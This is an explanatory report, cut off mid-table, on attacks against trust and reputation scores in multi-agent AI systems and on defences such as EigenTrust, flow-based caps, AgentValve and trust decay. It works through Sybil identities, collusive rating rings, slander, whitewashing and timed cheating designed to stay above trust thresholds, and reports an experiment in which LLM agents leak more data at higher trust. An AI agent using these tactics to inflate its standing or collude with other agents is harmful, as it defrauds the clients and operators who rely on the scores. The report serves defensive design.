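# Defences against trust-based attacks in multi-agent AI systems: detecting poisoned trust scores and collusive clusters

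## How agents use trust scores and how the scores are attacked

A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents in a setting where each can affect what the others do or know. Agents are programs that act and exchange messages with some autonomy, and most of those discussed today run on a large language model. The model plans a step, the software around it carries the step out (a web search, a payment, a message to another agent), and the model uses the result to plan the next step. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, defines agents by this loop.

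Agents that work together have to rely on one another, and many designs give each agent a trust score, a number that predicts how reliable it will be. When a small team of agents debates a question, the scores can determine how much each answer counts. An agent with a job to hand out can use them to choose among strangers. They can also determine whether a request for a file, a password or a tool is granted. Anyone who can falsify the scores can influence these decisions without breaking into anything. Trust poisoning means feeding false or staged evidence into a trust score so that it misleads those who use it.

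Much of this concerns a setting that is still developing. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that few deliberately connect agents to one another. The main exception was coding tools in which one agent hands sub-tasks to others. An organisation that runs every agent itself knows where each one came from and has little need for trust scores. The need is greater when agents from several organisations interact under shared rules, and greatest on the open internet, where nobody vouches for new agents.

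### An agent's own score and a shared reputation

The simplest trust score comes from first-hand experience. If agent A has hired agent B ten times and nine jobs went well, A might score B at 0.9. Other agents cannot distort that record with false reports. But it covers only agents that A has dealt with, and in a large market most pairs of agents never work together.

Reputation is a trust score that combines many parties' reports about past behaviour, as eBay does with ratings of sellers. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) describes registries that collect such feedback about agents, in the style of the Ethereum blockchain standard ERC-8004. Some systems publish one global score per agent, while in others each participant calculates its own scores, giving more weight to reports from agents it already trusts.

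*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) distinguishes reputation from trust slightly differently. It defines reputation as an agent's public history, and trust as the private threshold that a delegator sets for a particular task. An agent with an excellent reputation can still fall short of the threshold for moving money. A poisoned reputation therefore does harm only when it gets an agent past a delegator's threshold. *Trust Without Trusting* (2026) cites a classification by Hu and Rong in which reputation is one of six grounds for relying on an agent. The others include proofs, stakes and constraints.

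An endorsement is any act by which one agent raises another's standing, such as a rating, an upvote or a message of support. An interaction graph is a network with agents as nodes and their messages, ratings or payments as links. A collusive cluster is a group of agents in that graph that coordinate to raise one another's standing or lower an outsider's.

### What a high trust score gains an attacker

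Poisoning a trust score helps an attacker only if agents behave differently towards those they trust. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* by pairing a custodian agent, which held sensitive information, with a seeker agent, which needed help with a task. For each of 19 scenes, set in companies, a deep-sea expedition and a Mars colony, the researchers defined the minimum information the task required. For instance, a seeker drawing up a budget needs the team's total payroll but not a list of names and salaries. The researchers then set the custodian's trust in the seeker to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 and ran 1,488 dialogues between the agents, with no human, tools or network access.

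Their first measure, the Over-Exposure Rate, is the share of dialogues in which the custodian's final output went beyond the minimum. The second, Authorization Drift, is the variance of that rate across the three trust levels:

AD = ⅓ × [(OER₀.₁ − m)² + (OER₀.₅ − m)² + (OER₀.₉ − m)²], where m is the mean of the three rates.

Despite its name, it measures how strongly leakage depends on trust rather than measuring permissions. A system that leaks heavily at every trust level can therefore score close to zero. The researchers ran four models under AgentScope, a framework for connecting agents, and repeated the DeepSeek runs under two others, LangGraph and AutoGen.

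| Model and framework | Over-exposure at trust 0.1 | At 0.5 | At 0.9 | Authorization Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, AgentScope | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.0243 |
| DeepSeek, AgentScope | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.0268 |
| Qwen, AgentScope | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.0310 |
| Llama-3-8B, AgentScope | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.0783 |
| DeepSeek, LangGraph | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.0296 |
| DeepSeek, AutoGen | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.0068 |

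Average leakage rose with trust in every row. It also varied by framework. At the lowest trust level, DeepSeek leaked about three times as often under AutoGen as under AgentScope. LangGraph's drift value of 0.0296 looks wrong, because the formula gives about 0.009 from the average rates, while it reproduces the other five drift values. The paper's finding that LangGraph responds most strongly to trust is therefore doubtful.

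The experiment has larger limitations. The trust level acted partly through settings that made the custodian's refusals stricter or looser and its answers more or less detailed, so some of the rise in over-exposure follows from the design. In at least one scene, the prompt also stated the trust in words ("you trust Jay very much"). The results cover 342 combinations of scene, trust level, model and framework, with an average of between four and five dialogues for each, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. Xu and colleagues also report that trust improved task success, but the success figures they quote for Llama-3-8B are identical to its over-exposure rates, and the chart they cite plots over-exposure. The experiment therefore provides evidence that trust increases over-exposure, but no checkable evidence that it improves task success.

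The remaining evidence is modest, but it indicates that agents instructed to trust another agent tend to disclose more. Urgent or out-of-scope requests produced an over-exposure rate of 0.41, against 0.20 for open impersonation, which suggests that an attacker does better by posing as a hurried colleague than by issuing hostile commands. However, the researchers assigned the trust in these dialogues, so no agent had to earn or forge it.

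### Ways to attack a score

The standard taxonomy comes from *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems* (Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru, 2009), which was written with file-sharing networks and online markets in mind. The survey assumes that attackers are insiders with valid accounts and sorts attacks into five classes: self-promoting, slandering, whitewashing, orchestrated (combining several methods) and denial of service, which stops the system from computing or delivering scores. The attacks that matter most for agents fall within the first four.

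Self-promotion means falsely raising one's own standing. In a badly built system, a translation agent might submit praise for itself or alter its score before it reaches a customer. *Intelligent AI Delegation* points out a subtler version that involves no false report. The agent accepts only short, easy texts and builds a near-perfect record that predicts little about how well it would translate a legal contract.

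Sybil identities, which one party controls but presents as independent, make self-promotion easy. If the market adds one point for each good report and subtracts one for each bad report, an agent with 12 good reports and 8 bad ones has a score of 4. If its owner registers 20 fake customers who each file a good report, the score rises to 24, and the agent overtakes an honest rival with 20 good reports and no bad ones. Reid and colleagues attribute this weakness to the system's design, which treats the number of endorsers as a sign of trust but provides no way to detect that one party controls them all.

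Mutual endorsement does not require fake identities. For example, five translation agents with different owners can buy small jobs from one another and leave top ratings each time. The jobs are real, so a rule that accepts ratings only with proof of a transaction does not stop them. Hoffman and colleagues note that researchers observed this pattern in Maze, a file-sharing system. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce between agents, notes that language models can agree on a scheme in ordinary conversation, which is harder to detect than the explicit coordination mechanism that older trading algorithms needed.

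Slander, by contrast, lowers an agent's score through false reports. For example, three agents might report that a competitor delivered late when it did not. A single false report usually does little damage, so slanderers tend to work in groups. Making scores drop more slowly after bad reports protects the victims of slander, but it also delays the punishment of real misconduct. If the group behaves well otherwise, its slander may look just like a run of deserved complaints.

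In a build-then-betray attack, also known as an on-off attack, every early report is true. The translation agent does 200 jobs well, gains access to a client's confidential documents and sells them. If it then ruins 20 jobs in a row, a plain average still rates it 91% good, because its long history outweighs its recent conduct. Hoffman and colleagues call such agents traitors and discuss them under whitewashing. They also describe a team version, the oscillation attack, in which one group behaves well and boosts the scores of a second group that is cheating. The groups swap roles once the cheating group's scores fall too low.

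ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, defines whitewashing in the narrower sense of resetting a poor reputation by rejoining under a new identity. For example, a translation agent with many complaints disappears, and the same software registers the next day under another name. This works best where scores count only complaints, because a newcomer then looks as good as an agent with years of honest work. An agent's owner can also do the reverse, keeping the name and its good record while changing the program behind them. Classical reputation systems assume fairly stable identities, and *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) observes that they do not directly address the replacement of an agent's code.

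### Where a defence can act

A designer can control who may submit ratings, how the system combines them, which patterns it flags, and what a trusted agent may do.

Restrictions on who may rate are mainly meant to prevent Sybil identities and whitewashing. *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing* (2025) notes that a Sybil attack is feasible only if creating new identities takes little enough money or computation, so a system can charge a fee or require computing work for each one. Reid and colleagues instead propose tying every agent to a verified human or organisation, so that the system can disregard endorsements that all lead back to one owner. On the open internet, however, there may be no party with the standing to issue such identities. Even perfect identity checks would not stop the five translation agents with five real owners.

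Designers have more options in how the system combines ratings. It can give more weight to raters with good records, start from a few participants that it trusts in advance, make newcomers build up their scores gradually, or count recent conduct more heavily than old conduct (trust decay). Hoffman and colleagues describe drawbacks to most of these methods. An attacker who takes over a participant trusted in advance can do a lot of damage before anyone notices. Giving extra weight to recent bad reports exposes traitors sooner, but it also lets slanderers drive out honest agents if the system has no protection against false reports.

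Flagging means searching the interaction graph for suspicious groups, such as agents that deal almost exclusively with each other. In its strictest form, this means finding a clique, a set of nodes that all link to one another. Deciding whether a graph contains a clique of a given size is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly for every large graph, and practical detectors use approximations. Careful colluders also avoid forming a clique. For example, two of them may never interact, while one files complaints against any agent that complained about the other.

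Limiting what a trusted agent may do can help even when its trust score is wrong. Reid and colleagues recommend treating unknown counterparties as untrusted by default and capping an agent's rate of actions and use of resources. Xu and colleagues tested two such limits in their custodian experiment. One split sensitive information among several custodians so that no single agent could reveal all of it. At trust 0.9, this cut the over-exposure rate from 0.50 to 0.39 for DeepSeek and from 0.71 to 0.38 for Llama-3-8B. At trust 0.1, it raised the rate from 0.12 to 0.21 for DeepSeek and from 0.05 to 0.15 for Llama-3-8B, which the researchers attributed to extra messages that count as exposure under their strict measure. The other added a guardian agent that checked each reply against policy before it was sent. This lowered the high-trust rates to 0.40 for DeepSeek and 0.36 for Llama-3-8B, so more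 than a third of high-trust dialogues still leaked under either defence.

### Measuring whether a defence works

Studies of these defences mostly report one or more of three figures. One is attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attackers get the outcome they want. It needs to be compared with a baseline, which is how often the same outcome occurs without an attack. If a team of agents chooses the colluders' wrong answer in 30 of 100 debates, but would have chosen it in 25 without them, the attack accounts for only five.

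Detection accuracy is the share of all agents that a detector labels correctly. The false positive rate is the share of honest agents that it wrongly flags. Accuracy can mislead when colluders are rare. In a market with 1,000 agents, of which 20 collude, a detector that never flags anyone is 98% accurate. A second detector catches 18 of the 20 colluders and has a false positive rate of 5%, so it also flags 49 of the 980 honest agents. It is more useful than the first, but its accuracy is lower, at 94.9%. Because 49 of the 67 agents it flags are honest, a market that automatically expelled every flagged agent would harm more honest agents than colluders.

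Both detection figures can be calculated only if someone knows which agents colluded. In a simulation or staged experiment, the researchers know because they planted the colluders. In a deployed system, they need adjudicated labels, which are case-by-case findings on whether an agent colluded. Without these labels, they cannot calculate accuracy or a false positive rate from the number of flagged agents.

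## What can be proved about scores built from endorsements

A proof about a trust score requires no adjudicated labels or test market. It covers every attack that fits its assumptions, including those nobody has tried. It cannot establish whether a real market meets those assumptions, which is usually the harder question for the results below.

### How EigenTrust computes a score

Twenty fake customers can outvote honest ones if every endorsement counts the same. A natural fix is to weight each endorsement by how much others trust the endorser, and to calculate that trust in the same way. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) describes an algorithm that does this, designed for file-sharing networks. Researchers still use EigenTrust as a baseline in experiments with debating agents.

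Each agent starts from its own experience. If agent i has had sat(i,j) satisfactory dealings with agent j and unsat(i,j) unsatisfactory ones, its raw opinion of j is s(i,j) = sat(i,j) − unsat(i,j). It sets negative opinions to zero and divides each of the rest by their total:

c(i,j) = max(s(i,j), 0) / Σₖ max(s(i,k), 0)

Suppose a client has had eight good jobs and two bad ones from agent B, four good and one bad from C, and one good and three bad from D. Its raw opinions are 6, 3 and −2, and its normalised opinions are 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Each agent's normalised opinions add up to 1, so an attacker gains nothing by awarding its partner a million points. Normalising also limits slander, because the worst an agent can do to a rival through its ratings is to give it no trust. But it discards information, so D, which botched three jobs, looks the same as an agent the client has never met. Normalised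 opinions are also relative, so two agents with equal scores might both be excellent or both mediocre.

The normalised opinions form a matrix, C. An agent's global score is the sum of the trust it receives, with each endorsement weighted by the endorser's own global score. In matrix form, t = Cᵀt, where t is the list of all scores and Cᵀ is C with its rows and columns exchanged. A computer can solve this by starting from a guess and repeatedly multiplying it by Cᵀ. In a simulated network of 1,000 members, the scores settled in fewer than ten rounds.

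In this simple form, a group whose members endorse only one another would absorb trust and never pass any back. Kamvar and colleagues therefore have the designers name a few agents that they trust in advance, such as the network's founders. The list p divides one unit of trust among them, and the final formula mixes it into every round:

t = (1 − a)Cᵀt + a p

The constant a, between 0 and 1, sets how much trust comes directly from the list in each round. An agent with no positive opinions counts as trusting the list.

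An agent's score can be pictured as the share of time a walker spends at that agent while moving through the interaction graph. At each step, the walker jumps to a pre-trusted agent with probability a. Otherwise, it moves to another agent with probability proportional to the current agent's opinion of that agent.

### What a ring gains by endorsing only itself

Suppose honest agents, including the pre-trusted ones, send 5% of their trust to a ring whose members endorse only each other, and a = 0.1. Let x be the ring's share of all trust. In each round, the ring keeps its own x, receives 5% of the remaining 1 − x, and loses a tenth of both to the pre-trusted list:

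x = 0.9(x + 0.05(1 − x))

This gives x = 0.045/0.145, or about 31%. If the ring's members spread their trust as honest agents do, the ring's share would be 0.9 × 0.05 = 4.5%. Refusing to endorse outsiders multiplies that share almost sevenfold, because a walker that enters the ring can leave only by jumping to the list, which takes ten steps on average.

If h is the share of honest trust that reaches the ring, the general solution is x = (1 − a)h / (a + (1 − a)h).

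| Honest trust reaching the ring | a | Ring's share if it endorses as honest agents do | Ring's share if it endorses only itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1 | 4.5% | 31.0% |
| 5% | 0.5 | 2.5% | 4.8% |
| 1% | 0.1 | 0.9% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 0.5 | 0.5% | 1.0% |

The number of ring members does not appear in the formula, so a ring of five agents holds the same 31% as a ring of 5,000 if both attract the same 5% of honest trust. In that respect EigenTrust is far better than a plain count of endorsements. But an attacker still gains from adding a single fake identity. With a = 0.1, an attacker that works alone and cannot rate itself would hold about 4.3%. If it registers one fake partner and the two endorse only each other, the attacker's score rises to about 16%, and the partner holds almost 15%.

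Raising a to 0.5 nearly removes the ring's advantage, but the scores then depend heavily on the pre-trusted list. About 66% of all trust reaches its holder through chains of four or more endorsements from the list when a = 0.1, but only about 6% does when a = 0.5. An honest agent many endorsements away from the list would therefore score close to zero, however good its record. The list also becomes a more attractive target. If one of three equally weighted pre-trusted agents joins the ring, the ring's share rises from 4.8% to about 37% at a = 0.5, compared with a rise from 31% to 54% at a = 0.1.

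Kamvar and colleagues' simulations look more favourable than this calculation. In one of them, colluders who always supplied bad files made up 40% of the network. About 87% of downloads were bad without trust scores, and about 10% were bad with EigenTrust. About half of that 10% came from honest members' mistakes, which the researchers set at 5%. The simulations are compatible with the calculation because colluders who never do good work attract almost no honest trust, so h is near zero and the ring has almost no trust to multiply.

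The simulated attacks worked better once the colluders earned some trust. In a network of 53 good members and 20 colluders, the colluders did the most damage when they supplied good files half the time, which made 28% of downloads bad. They needed fewer good uploads to cause the same damage when they split the roles, with some supplying only good files and giving all their trust to partners that supplied only bad ones. For about 500 good uploads, this team caused around 5,000 bad downloads, against about 2,500 when each colluder mixed good and bad files. The colluders that supplied only good files could not be identified from their own service records.

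### Why participants cannot tell fake identities apart

EigenTrust still depends on counting identities in one step of its distributed version, where several members compute each score and settle disagreements by majority vote. Kamvar and colleagues estimate that a group making up more than 40% of the network could sway those votes, but they consider such a group unlikely unless one party created its members.

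*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) examined whether participants can rule that out for themselves. Its model has no central authority to vouch for identities. Participants know one another only through messages, and honest ones follow whatever rules the designer sets. The other assumptions favour the defenders, since every message arrives and encryption works. Anything proved impossible in this model should therefore also be impossible under harsher conditions.

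Without an authority, two identities can prove that they belong to different parties only by doing something one party could not do alone, such as each solving a computing puzzle within the same minute. Douceur's proofs show how an attacker can pass such tests. An attacker with 50 times the computing power of the weakest honest member can solve 50 puzzles in that minute and so present 50 identities. If the tests take place at different times, the attacker can present any number of identities, because it can reuse the same machine for each puzzle.

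Requiring newcomers to be endorsed by existing members does not keep out fake identities. If a market admits any newcomer that three members endorse, three colluding members can admit an unlimited number of fake identities. A single attacker can do the same if it has the resources of four of the weakest members, because that is enough to get three identities accepted directly, and those three can endorse the rest. Even an attacker with minimal resources can get fake identities accepted if honest members do not run their tests at the same time. With 100 honest members and a requirement of five endorsements, it can present a different identity to each of 20 groups of five in turn and get all 20 accepted.

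Douceur concludes that a system without an authority can resist Sybil identities only if all participants have nearly equal resources, everyone tests all identities simultaneously, and the number of endorsements required exceeds the number of dishonest participants. The four underlying results are theorems with short proofs, but his claim that no large system can meet these conditions is a judgement. That judgement seems, if anything, more likely to hold for AI agents than for the file-sharers of 2002, because anyone can now rent a great deal of computing power for a few minutes.

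Besides explicit authorities such as certificate offices, Douceur counts internet addresses as an implicit authority, since a central body allocates them. He warns that a system relying on them may lose its protection when that body changes its rules. The proposal by Reid and colleagues to tie each agent to a verified person or organisation would supply an explicit authority.

### Scores that treat all identities alike

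Douceur's result concerns telling identities apart, but a scoring rule might not need to do so if fake identities gave their owner no advantage. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, studied which rules have this property, called sybilproofness. They treated reputation as a function of a fixed graph of trust links and proved that no symmetric function is sybilproof, except the useless one that gives everyone the same score. A symmetric function depends only on the pattern of links, so exchanging two agents' names and links also exchanges their scores.

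An attacker can defeat any symmetric rule by copying the endorsement graph. Suppose a market has 100 agents and the attacker ranks 80th. The attacker registers 100 fake identities, one for each real agent, and reproduces the real agents' endorsements among the fakes. The graph now consists of two identical halves. A symmetric rule must give the top agent and its copy the same score, so the attacker owns an identity that ties for first place, even though no honest agent has endorsed it. The argument assumes that identities are free and that the attacker can see the whole graph, which is often true of public registries.

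Plain means and medians of ratings are symmetric, and so is EigenTrust if p spreads trust equally over all agents. A rule falls outside the theorem only if it treats some agents differently from the start, either through a pre-trusted list or by computing each score from the viewpoint of the agent that will use it. Such a rule can still be manipulated. In EigenTrust with a proper pre-trusted list, one fake partner raised the attacker's score from 4.3% to 16%.

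For asymmetric scores, Cheng and Friedman defined a general family based on paths and flows through the graph and gave conditions under which its members are sybilproof. Results in this area depend on how the attacker's benefit is defined. An earlier proof concluded that certain systems in which agents do work for one another cannot prevent highly profitable Sybil attacks. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) showed that this impossibility disappears under a more rigorous definition of that benefit.

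### Capping the attackers' gain with flows

Flow-based scores give each link between agents a capacity, which is the amount that one agent is willing to risk on the other. The evaluator's trust in a target is the maximum flow between them, the most that can travel from the evaluator to the target along all paths combined without exceeding any link's capacity.

The bound on fake identities follows from dividing the network into two regions, one containing the honest agents, including the evaluator, and the other containing all the attackers' identities. Every path from the evaluator to an attacker must use at least one link that crosses from the honest region into the attackers' region. The total flow into the attackers' region therefore cannot exceed the combined capacity of the crossing links. If there are three such links, each with a capacity of 2, the total flow is at most 6.

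Nothing the attackers do among themselves changes that sum. They can add 10,000 identities and join them with links of capacity 1,000, but none of those links crosses the boundary. Circulating trust inside the group, which raised a ring's share from 4.5% to 31% under EigenTrust, does not help them here. The bound does not depend on who owns an identity, so it also holds for colluders with separate owners, such as the five translation agents that buy small jobs from one another. For the same reason, perfect identity checks would not tighten it.

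The total stays capped at 6 only if the system deducts capacity as agents use it. If a market instead computes a separate flow score for each identity, 1,000 fake identities can each score 6, because every calculation reuses the full capacity of the same three links. A client that risks 6 on each identity could lose 6,000. The cap also limits only self-promotion, not slander. If the only path from a client to a rival runs through an attacker, the attacker can cut the rival's score to zero by withdrawing its own link.

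### AgentValve: a flow bound on payments

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) applies the bound to money. In its design, a client agent can pay a provider only if trust links with enough spare capacity connect them. The design adapts Bazaar, a 2011 system for limiting fraud in online marketplaces, to markets without a central operator.

The client finds one or more paths to the provider using software outside the blockchain, then submits them to a smart contract, a program that the blockchain runs. In a single step, the contract checks the capacity of every link, transfers the payment and reserves the corresponding capacity. No other payment can use that capacity until the client rates the job. A positive rating releases the reserved capacity and creates a direct link from client to provider, with a capacity equal to the payment. A neutral rating only releases the reserved capacity,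 and a negative rating destroys it. If the client does not rate the job before a deadline, the contract treats the rating as neutral.

Each unit of capacity on the links from honest agents to attackers can support only one payment at a time, so the flow bound now covers all attackers jointly. Zhang and colleagues prove that honest agents' exposure at any moment, including unrated payments and any further payments the system would admit, is at most the total capacity of those links. With three links of capacity 2, honest agents can have at most 6 at risk, whether the attacker runs one identity or 10,000.

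The guarantee applies to a single moment, and losses can add up over time. Suppose the attacker does a job worth 2 properly and receives a positive rating. The client's new link raises the cap from 6 to 8. After 100 such jobs the cap is 206, all of which the attacker could then try to steal at once. AgentValve therefore limits a build-then-betray attack but does not prevent it. The most the attacker can steal at once depends on the payments that honest clients have already made and rated positively, plus whatever capacity the attacker had at the start or bought. This limit relies on clients recognising bad work. Zhang and colleagues concede that if a client fails to notice a fraud before the deadline, the neutral outcome restores the capacity and the attacker can use it again.

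Malicious buyers could also route payments through honest agents and then file false complaints, destroying capacity that honest buyers need. The attackers must first pay honest providers, since only those payments create links from attackers into the honest region. AgentValve limits each path to H links, so the attackers can destroy at most H − 1 units of capacity between honest agents for each unit they have paid to honest providers. This bound counts gross payments. If a provider refunds the money, the capacity created by the payment remains, so the real cost of an attack could be lower.

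### What the tests add to the proof

Zhang and colleagues tested a prototype on a local copy of the Ethereum environment. They built a trust graph from Ethereum transactions between owners of registered agents from 29 January to 2 August 2026. The graph has 1,055 owners and 1,628 links, with a median capacity of 0.00494 ether, about $12 at their exchange rate. They assumed that every past transfer had ended in a satisfied customer, an assumption they call optimistic.

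The Sybil test labelled five regions of this graph as hostile and attached between 1 and 10,000 fake identities to each. It compared AgentValve with two simple policies, one that counts positive reports and one that adds up the reported value of transactions. All three policies were set to allow the same exposure for one identity. With 10,000 identities, the simple policies allowed 10,000 times as much exposure, while the exposure AgentValve allowed stayed the same.

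This result mostly confirms that the software does what the theorem requires. The comparison policies had no limit, so they were certain to fail, and no language model chose a provider or tried to persuade an honest agent to trust it. The false-complaint tests are more informative because they show how close an attack can come to its theoretical limit. On an artificial path of 16 links, the attackers destroyed exactly 15 units per unit paid. On the graph drawn from Ethereum, where narrow links restrict the flow, the average peaked at 3.6.

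The proof takes the honest agents' links as given, so its usefulness depends on how cautiously those agents extend them. If 50 honest clients each open a link of capacity 2 to an attacker, the theorem still holds, but the cap is 100 instead of 6. The cap can also rise when an attacker takes over a trusted agent. If 200 clients have links of capacity 2 to a reliable translation agent and an attacker takes control of it, all 200 links now cross into the attackers' region, and the cap rises by up to 400. A high score under such a scheme makes an agent worth taking over, and the flow calculation cannot detect the takeover.

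### The cost to newcomers and to thin markets

A flow-based score gives a new identity no trust until an established agent links to it. This makes fake identities worthless, but it also shuts out honest newcomers. Every design has to give newcomers some way to gain trust, and attackers can use it too.

Kamvar and colleagues give new members a score of zero and choose a member with that score 10% of the time. An attacker can flood this group with disposable identities. If 990 of its 1,000 members are fake and selection within the group is random, the ten honest newcomers together receive 1% of the group's traffic, or 0.1% of the total. They suggest an entry test, such as reading distorted text in an image, but this is poorly suited to a market of AI agents because the honest applicants are also programs.

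AgentValve charges for entry instead. Its designers appoint TrustRoots, agents assumed to be honest, and give them a limited budget of capacity. A new provider pays a non-refundable fee and receives a link from a TrustRoot with a capacity equal to the fee. Splitting the fee among many fake identities therefore buys no extra capacity. But an honest newcomer must also pay $50 before it can accept a first job worth $50 through this route. A wealthy attacker could also use up the budget and leave honest newcomers waiting until the TrustRoots replenish it.

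New buyers face a lower barrier because a TrustRoot can stand in for their missing first link. Ethereum also charges a network fee for running the contract on every payment. Zhang and colleagues estimate this fee at $0.04 to $0.21 for admitting a payment over a single direct link, which is a lot for a job that costs a few cents.

In a thin market, many payments can fail even when all members are honest. Zhang and colleagues tried 100 payments on the Ethereum-derived graph, each no larger than the median link capacity. With up to eight paths per payment and at most ten links per path, the system admitted 50. Of the other 50, 44 would have failed under any path limits, because the links between buyer and seller could not carry the amount. This result overstates how freely two strangers could trade, because all 100 payments were between owners already connected by a path, and only 1.8% of possible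 buyer-seller pairs in the graph had one. Removing the most central link would cut off almost 12% of those connected pairs.

Disruption may be less in practice. About 87% of the recorded transfers were repeat payments between the same two owners in the same direction, and a satisfied client can use its direct link for those. AgentValve also admitted every test payment at the same limits on an artificial graph of 8,192 agents with six outgoing links each. However, those links were placed at random, and it is unknown whether a real market of agents would become as evenly connected.

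## Trust decay and discounted ratings in calculation and simulation

A flow bound limits how much attackers can take, whatever their plan, but it does not help a client decide whether an agent that worked honestly last year is still honest. Build-then-betray attacks exploit that gap. The usual remedy is trust decay, which means discounting old evidence. The case for it rests mostly on arithmetic simple enough to check by hand and on simulations in which researchers scripted every attacker's behaviour.

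### A score built from good and bad outcomes

Many trust scores for agents start from the Beta reputation score, which Jøsang and Ismail proposed in 2002. If an agent has r good outcomes and s bad ones on record, its score is

(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

The result estimates the chance that the agent's next job will go well. The formula assumes that every level of reliability between 0 and 1 is equally likely before there is any evidence (*Personalized multi-faceted trust modeling to determine trust links in social media*, 2021), so an agent without a record scores 0.5. One good job raises the score to 0.67, and 50 raise it to 0.98.

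Those 50 jobs also let the agent deliberately ruin 11 jobs in a row and still score 0.81. A twelfth bad job takes its score below 0.8.

Decay shrinks that cushion by multiplying both r and s by a factor λ between 0 and 1 before each new outcome is added. With λ = 0.9, a job from ten jobs ago counts for about a third of a new one, and r + s can never exceed 10. The table follows an agent through 50 good jobs, two bad ones and three more good ones. Its last column also counts each failure as three.

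| Stage | No decay | λ = 0.9 | λ = 0.9, failures count triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 50 good jobs | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| After one bad job | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| After two bad jobs | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| After three more good jobs | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.65 |

With decay, the second bad job already takes the agent below 0.8, but three good jobs bring it back up because decay discounts failures as quickly as successes. An agent can exploit this by spacing out its cheating. Suppose clients offer valuable jobs only to agents that score at least 0.8, while small jobs are open to everyone. Under λ = 0.9, the agent can repeatedly ruin one valuable job and then do five small jobs honestly, and it will meet the threshold each time it cheats. Without decay, the same tactic lets it ruin one job in five instead of one in six. Decay therefore protects well against a sudden betrayal but very little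 against steady cheating.

### Making trust fall faster than it rises

The heavier penalty addresses this weakness. After two bad jobs, an agent whose failures count triple needs 12 good jobs instead of three to return to 0.8. The patient cheat can now ruin only one job in 11. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (Nipu, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) uses the same threefold penalty in its simulation, and the scores in *DynaTrust* (2026) also rise slowly and fall sharply.

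Honest agents pay for this protection, because a client often cannot tell a mistake from a betrayal. Let ρ be the share of jobs that an agent does well and ω the weight of a failure. Over time, its good count grows in proportion to ρ and its bad count in proportion to ω(1 − ρ), so its score settles around

ρ / (ρ + ω(1 − ρ))

This is the formula that Nipu and colleagues derive for their version of the score, which omits the added 1 and 2. The decay factor cancels out, so slower decay does not reduce the penalty. An honest agent that succeeds 90% of the time settles at 0.75 when failures count triple, so a client with a threshold of 0.8 would reject it. To settle above 0.8, it would need to succeed about 92% of the time.

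### Starting again under a new name

A penalty works only on an agent that keeps its identity. With λ = 0.9, a newcomer that starts at 0.5 reaches 0.8 after four good jobs. Under the threefold penalty, an agent with a long good record needs six good jobs to recover from one failure and 12 to recover from two. It would recover faster by whitewashing, which means registering again under a new identity. The harsher the penalty, the sooner whitewashing becomes the faster way to recover, and decay has no effect on an abandoned record.

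The designer could start newcomers at a lower score, but honest newcomers would suffer too. Friedman and Resnick examined this trade-off in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). In their model, members of a large population meet at random, sometimes make mistakes, and can change names at will. A good deal of cooperation can survive if newcomers accept poor treatment from established members. They proved that no other stable convention does much better, so some mistreatment of newcomers comes with letting members change names freely.

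An entry fee lets members trust newcomers immediately, but it keeps out those who would gain little from joining. AgentValve's non-refundable fee has the same drawback. Friedman and Resnick also discussed free pseudonyms that a person cannot replace. These would stop whitewashing if someone can ensure that each person gets only one.

### Decay by the clock in Cairn

Discounting the counts only when a new outcome arrives leaves an idle agent's score unchanged, however long it has been idle. An attacker can exploit this by buying or taking over a dormant agent with a good record. *A Trust Management and Misbehaviour Detection Mechanism for Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2019 paper on vehicles that share sensor data, argues that trust should decay into uncertainty over time, because a sensor that worked well long ago may have degraded.

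Chard, Ellerm and colleagues applied this idea in Cairn, a rating service they built for agents and describe in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026). An agent looks up a tool, data source or other agent before using it and files a rating afterwards. Each rating has a score from 0 (harmful) to 1 (flawless) and a weight of up to 1, which the rater chooses based on the strength of its evidence. A rating with score q and weight w adds wq to the good count r and w(1 − q) to the bad count s. Both counts halve every three days.

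Cairn then corrects for thin evidence. If n = r + s is the evidence left after decay, its confidence is c = n/(n + 3), and the published score is

c × (r + 1)/(r + s + 2) + (1 − c) × ½

With little evidence, the score stays close to 0.5. One rating of 0 at full weight lowers an unrated agent's score only to 0.458. Cairn also publishes the confidence, so a client can tell an agent that nobody has rated from one with a mixed record. Cairn does not recommend agents with a confidence below 0.3.

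The three-day half-life penalises honest agents that work rarely. An agent that does one flawless job a week, and receives a full rating for it, never gets past a confidence of 0.29, so it never appears among the recommendations. With one flawless job a day, it scores about 0.7.

Colluders avoid this problem by rating each other often enough to keep their evidence recent. Suppose one of five colluding translation agents receives three top ratings a day from each of its four partners. It also takes one outside client a day, cheats that client, and receives a 0. Its score settles at about 0.89, well above that of the honest agent with one flawless job a day. The scoring formula does not account for who filed a rating, so 12 ratings from four partners count as much as 12 from strangers. Decay even helps the ring, because its ratings arrive more often than honest ones.

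### Cairn against simulated attackers

Chard and colleagues tested the scoring in a simulation where agents repeatedly chose a partner, received a right or wrong answer, and submitted a rating. They averaged the results over 100 runs. They set the constant in the confidence formula to 5 instead of the default scorer's 3, which makes scores respond more slowly when there is little evidence.

| Simulated agent | Its answers | Its ratings of others | Result |
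|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | Right with a fixed probability | Truthful | Final scores within 0.017 of true accuracy, on average |
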